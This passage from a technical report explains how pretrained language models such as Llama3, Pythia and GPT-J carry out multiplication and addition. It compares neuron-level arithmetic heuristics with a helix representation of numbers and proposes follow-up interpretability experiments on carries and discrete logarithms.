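1. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.
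2. They kept the most important parts, replaced all the others with their average outputs, and checked how well the reduced model still scored the right answer.
3. In the second half of the network, they ranked individual MLP neurons in the same way and kept the top 200 per layer, about 1.5%.
4. They compared the problems that activate each neuron most with the problems that fit a simple rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180". An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match.

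Multiplication needed 20 attention heads to keep about 90% of the right answer's relative score, while addition needed only 6 to keep 97%. These percentages compare the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that the reduced model gets 90% of products right.

Four of the neurons for multiplication give an idea of the rules:

| Problems that activate the neuron | Some of the numbers it favors |
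|---|---|
| The product is divisible by 5 | 320, 360, 770, 630 |
| A factor is divisible by 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
| The product is even and between 150 and 180 | 170, 162, 156, 160 |
| The second factor is below 100 and ends in 1 | no clear pattern |

None of these rules is enough on its own to find a product, but a few together can be. For example, 12 × 13 must be even and divisible by 13, and the only such number between 150 and 180 is 156. The neuron for factors that end in 1 probably works less directly, by providing information that later layers use.

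#### How much the heuristics explain

About 91% of the top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They then chose neurons separately for each problem, based on the rules it fit. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero.

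These figures combine all four arithmetic operations, so they don't show how much the heuristics explain for multiplication alone. Still, they are better evidence than the matches, since someone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The accuracy on these products varies widely between models:

| Model | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 84% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% |
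| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 46% |

The products are quite easy. For the Llama models, about a fifth of the problems that meet the conditions have 0 or 1 as a factor. The share is higher for GPT-J and Pythia, whose limit for a single token is 520. That could be why these two models do no worse, or not much worse, at multiplication than at addition.

The heuristics also don't explain how the model estimates the product in the first place. A neuron that responds to products between 150 and 180 needs an input that already contains such an estimate. For addition, a linear map can simply add the two numbers. But no weighted sum of two factors can exactly pick out the pairs whose product falls in this range, which include 2 × 80, 10 × 16 and 12 × 13.

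Llama 3 has a direct way to make this estimate. Each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two readings of the hidden state, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. If one reading is proportional to a and the other to b, the result is roughly proportional to ab. GPT-J and Pythia have simpler MLPs, so they would have to approximate the product another way, such as with the squares described at the start of the report. Nikankin and colleagues don't trace where the neurons' estimate comes from.

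### How both accounts can be true

The helix mainly describes how a model represents a number, and the heuristics describe how individual neurons use that representation. A neuron that takes input only from the period-10 circle and has a high threshold might respond to numbers that end in 3, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a rule for the last digit. Similarly, a neuron that takes input from the line could respond to a range of numbers.

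Both studies also find that the first layer builds much of the model's representation of a number. In GPT-J, the helix fits the representation much better after that layer than before it. In Llama3-8B, neurons in the first MLP respond to features such as "ends in 8" or "greater than 100", which later neurons can combine.

For addition, the two accounts partly overlap even at the level of neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as linear and periodic functions of a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with the values from these functions, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. Many neurons with simple rules can therefore together approximate a rotation.

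The accounts are harder to reconcile for multiplication. The neuron for multiples of 13, for example, doesn't match any of the helix's four periods. A nonlinear layer could still detect multiples of 13 from the helix, because the period-100 circle gives every number below 100 its own point. But the result for a × 1.5 suggests that models also use information about numbers that the helix leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues say waves are only part of the explanation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods.

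One could test whether the heuristics depend on the helix by removing it from the factors' hidden states and recording which neurons stop following their rules. The heuristics would depend on the helix if nearly all the neurons important for multiplication stopped doing so. If the neuron for multiples of 13 kept working, it would have to use other information.

### Discrete logarithms, running sums and carries

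Neither study tests for the structures that explain multiplication in small trained networks. The helix uses periodic functions of the numbers themselves rather than of their discrete logarithms, and the list of heuristics doesn't include running sums or carries.

Discrete logarithms of whole numbers would help a pretrained model little, because ordinary multiplication has no modulus. But the model could use them to find the last digit of a product, which is the product modulo 10. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, so the model could multiply these digits by adding their exponents. For 7 × 9 = 63, the exponents are 3 and 2, and their sum, 5, is one full cycle of 4 plus 1, which gives 3. The digits 2, 4, 8 and 6 form a similar cycle. Sorting the digits in these orders before looking for periodic patterns in their representations would show whether a model uses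 the cycles. But there are only 100 pairs of digits, so the model may memorize the table instead.

The problems in the two studies have single-token answers, so the model never has to write one column and pass a carry to the next. Studying running sums and carries would require different problems. Satariyan and colleagues argue that the ring of carries in their small network doesn't contradict the heuristics in pretrained models, because ordinary training data never forced those models to carry systematically. The single-token answers are a simpler reason why such a ring might not have shown up in the pretrained models.

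Qwen3.5-397B would be a good model for such a test because it gets about nine in ten four-digit products right without written steps, researchers can run it themselves, and Qwen models write one digit per token. A probe at each prediction slot could look for the running sum, but it would need to do clearly better than an estimate from the input digits alone. Researchers could then transfer hidden states between problems with different carries, as Satariyan and colleagues did.
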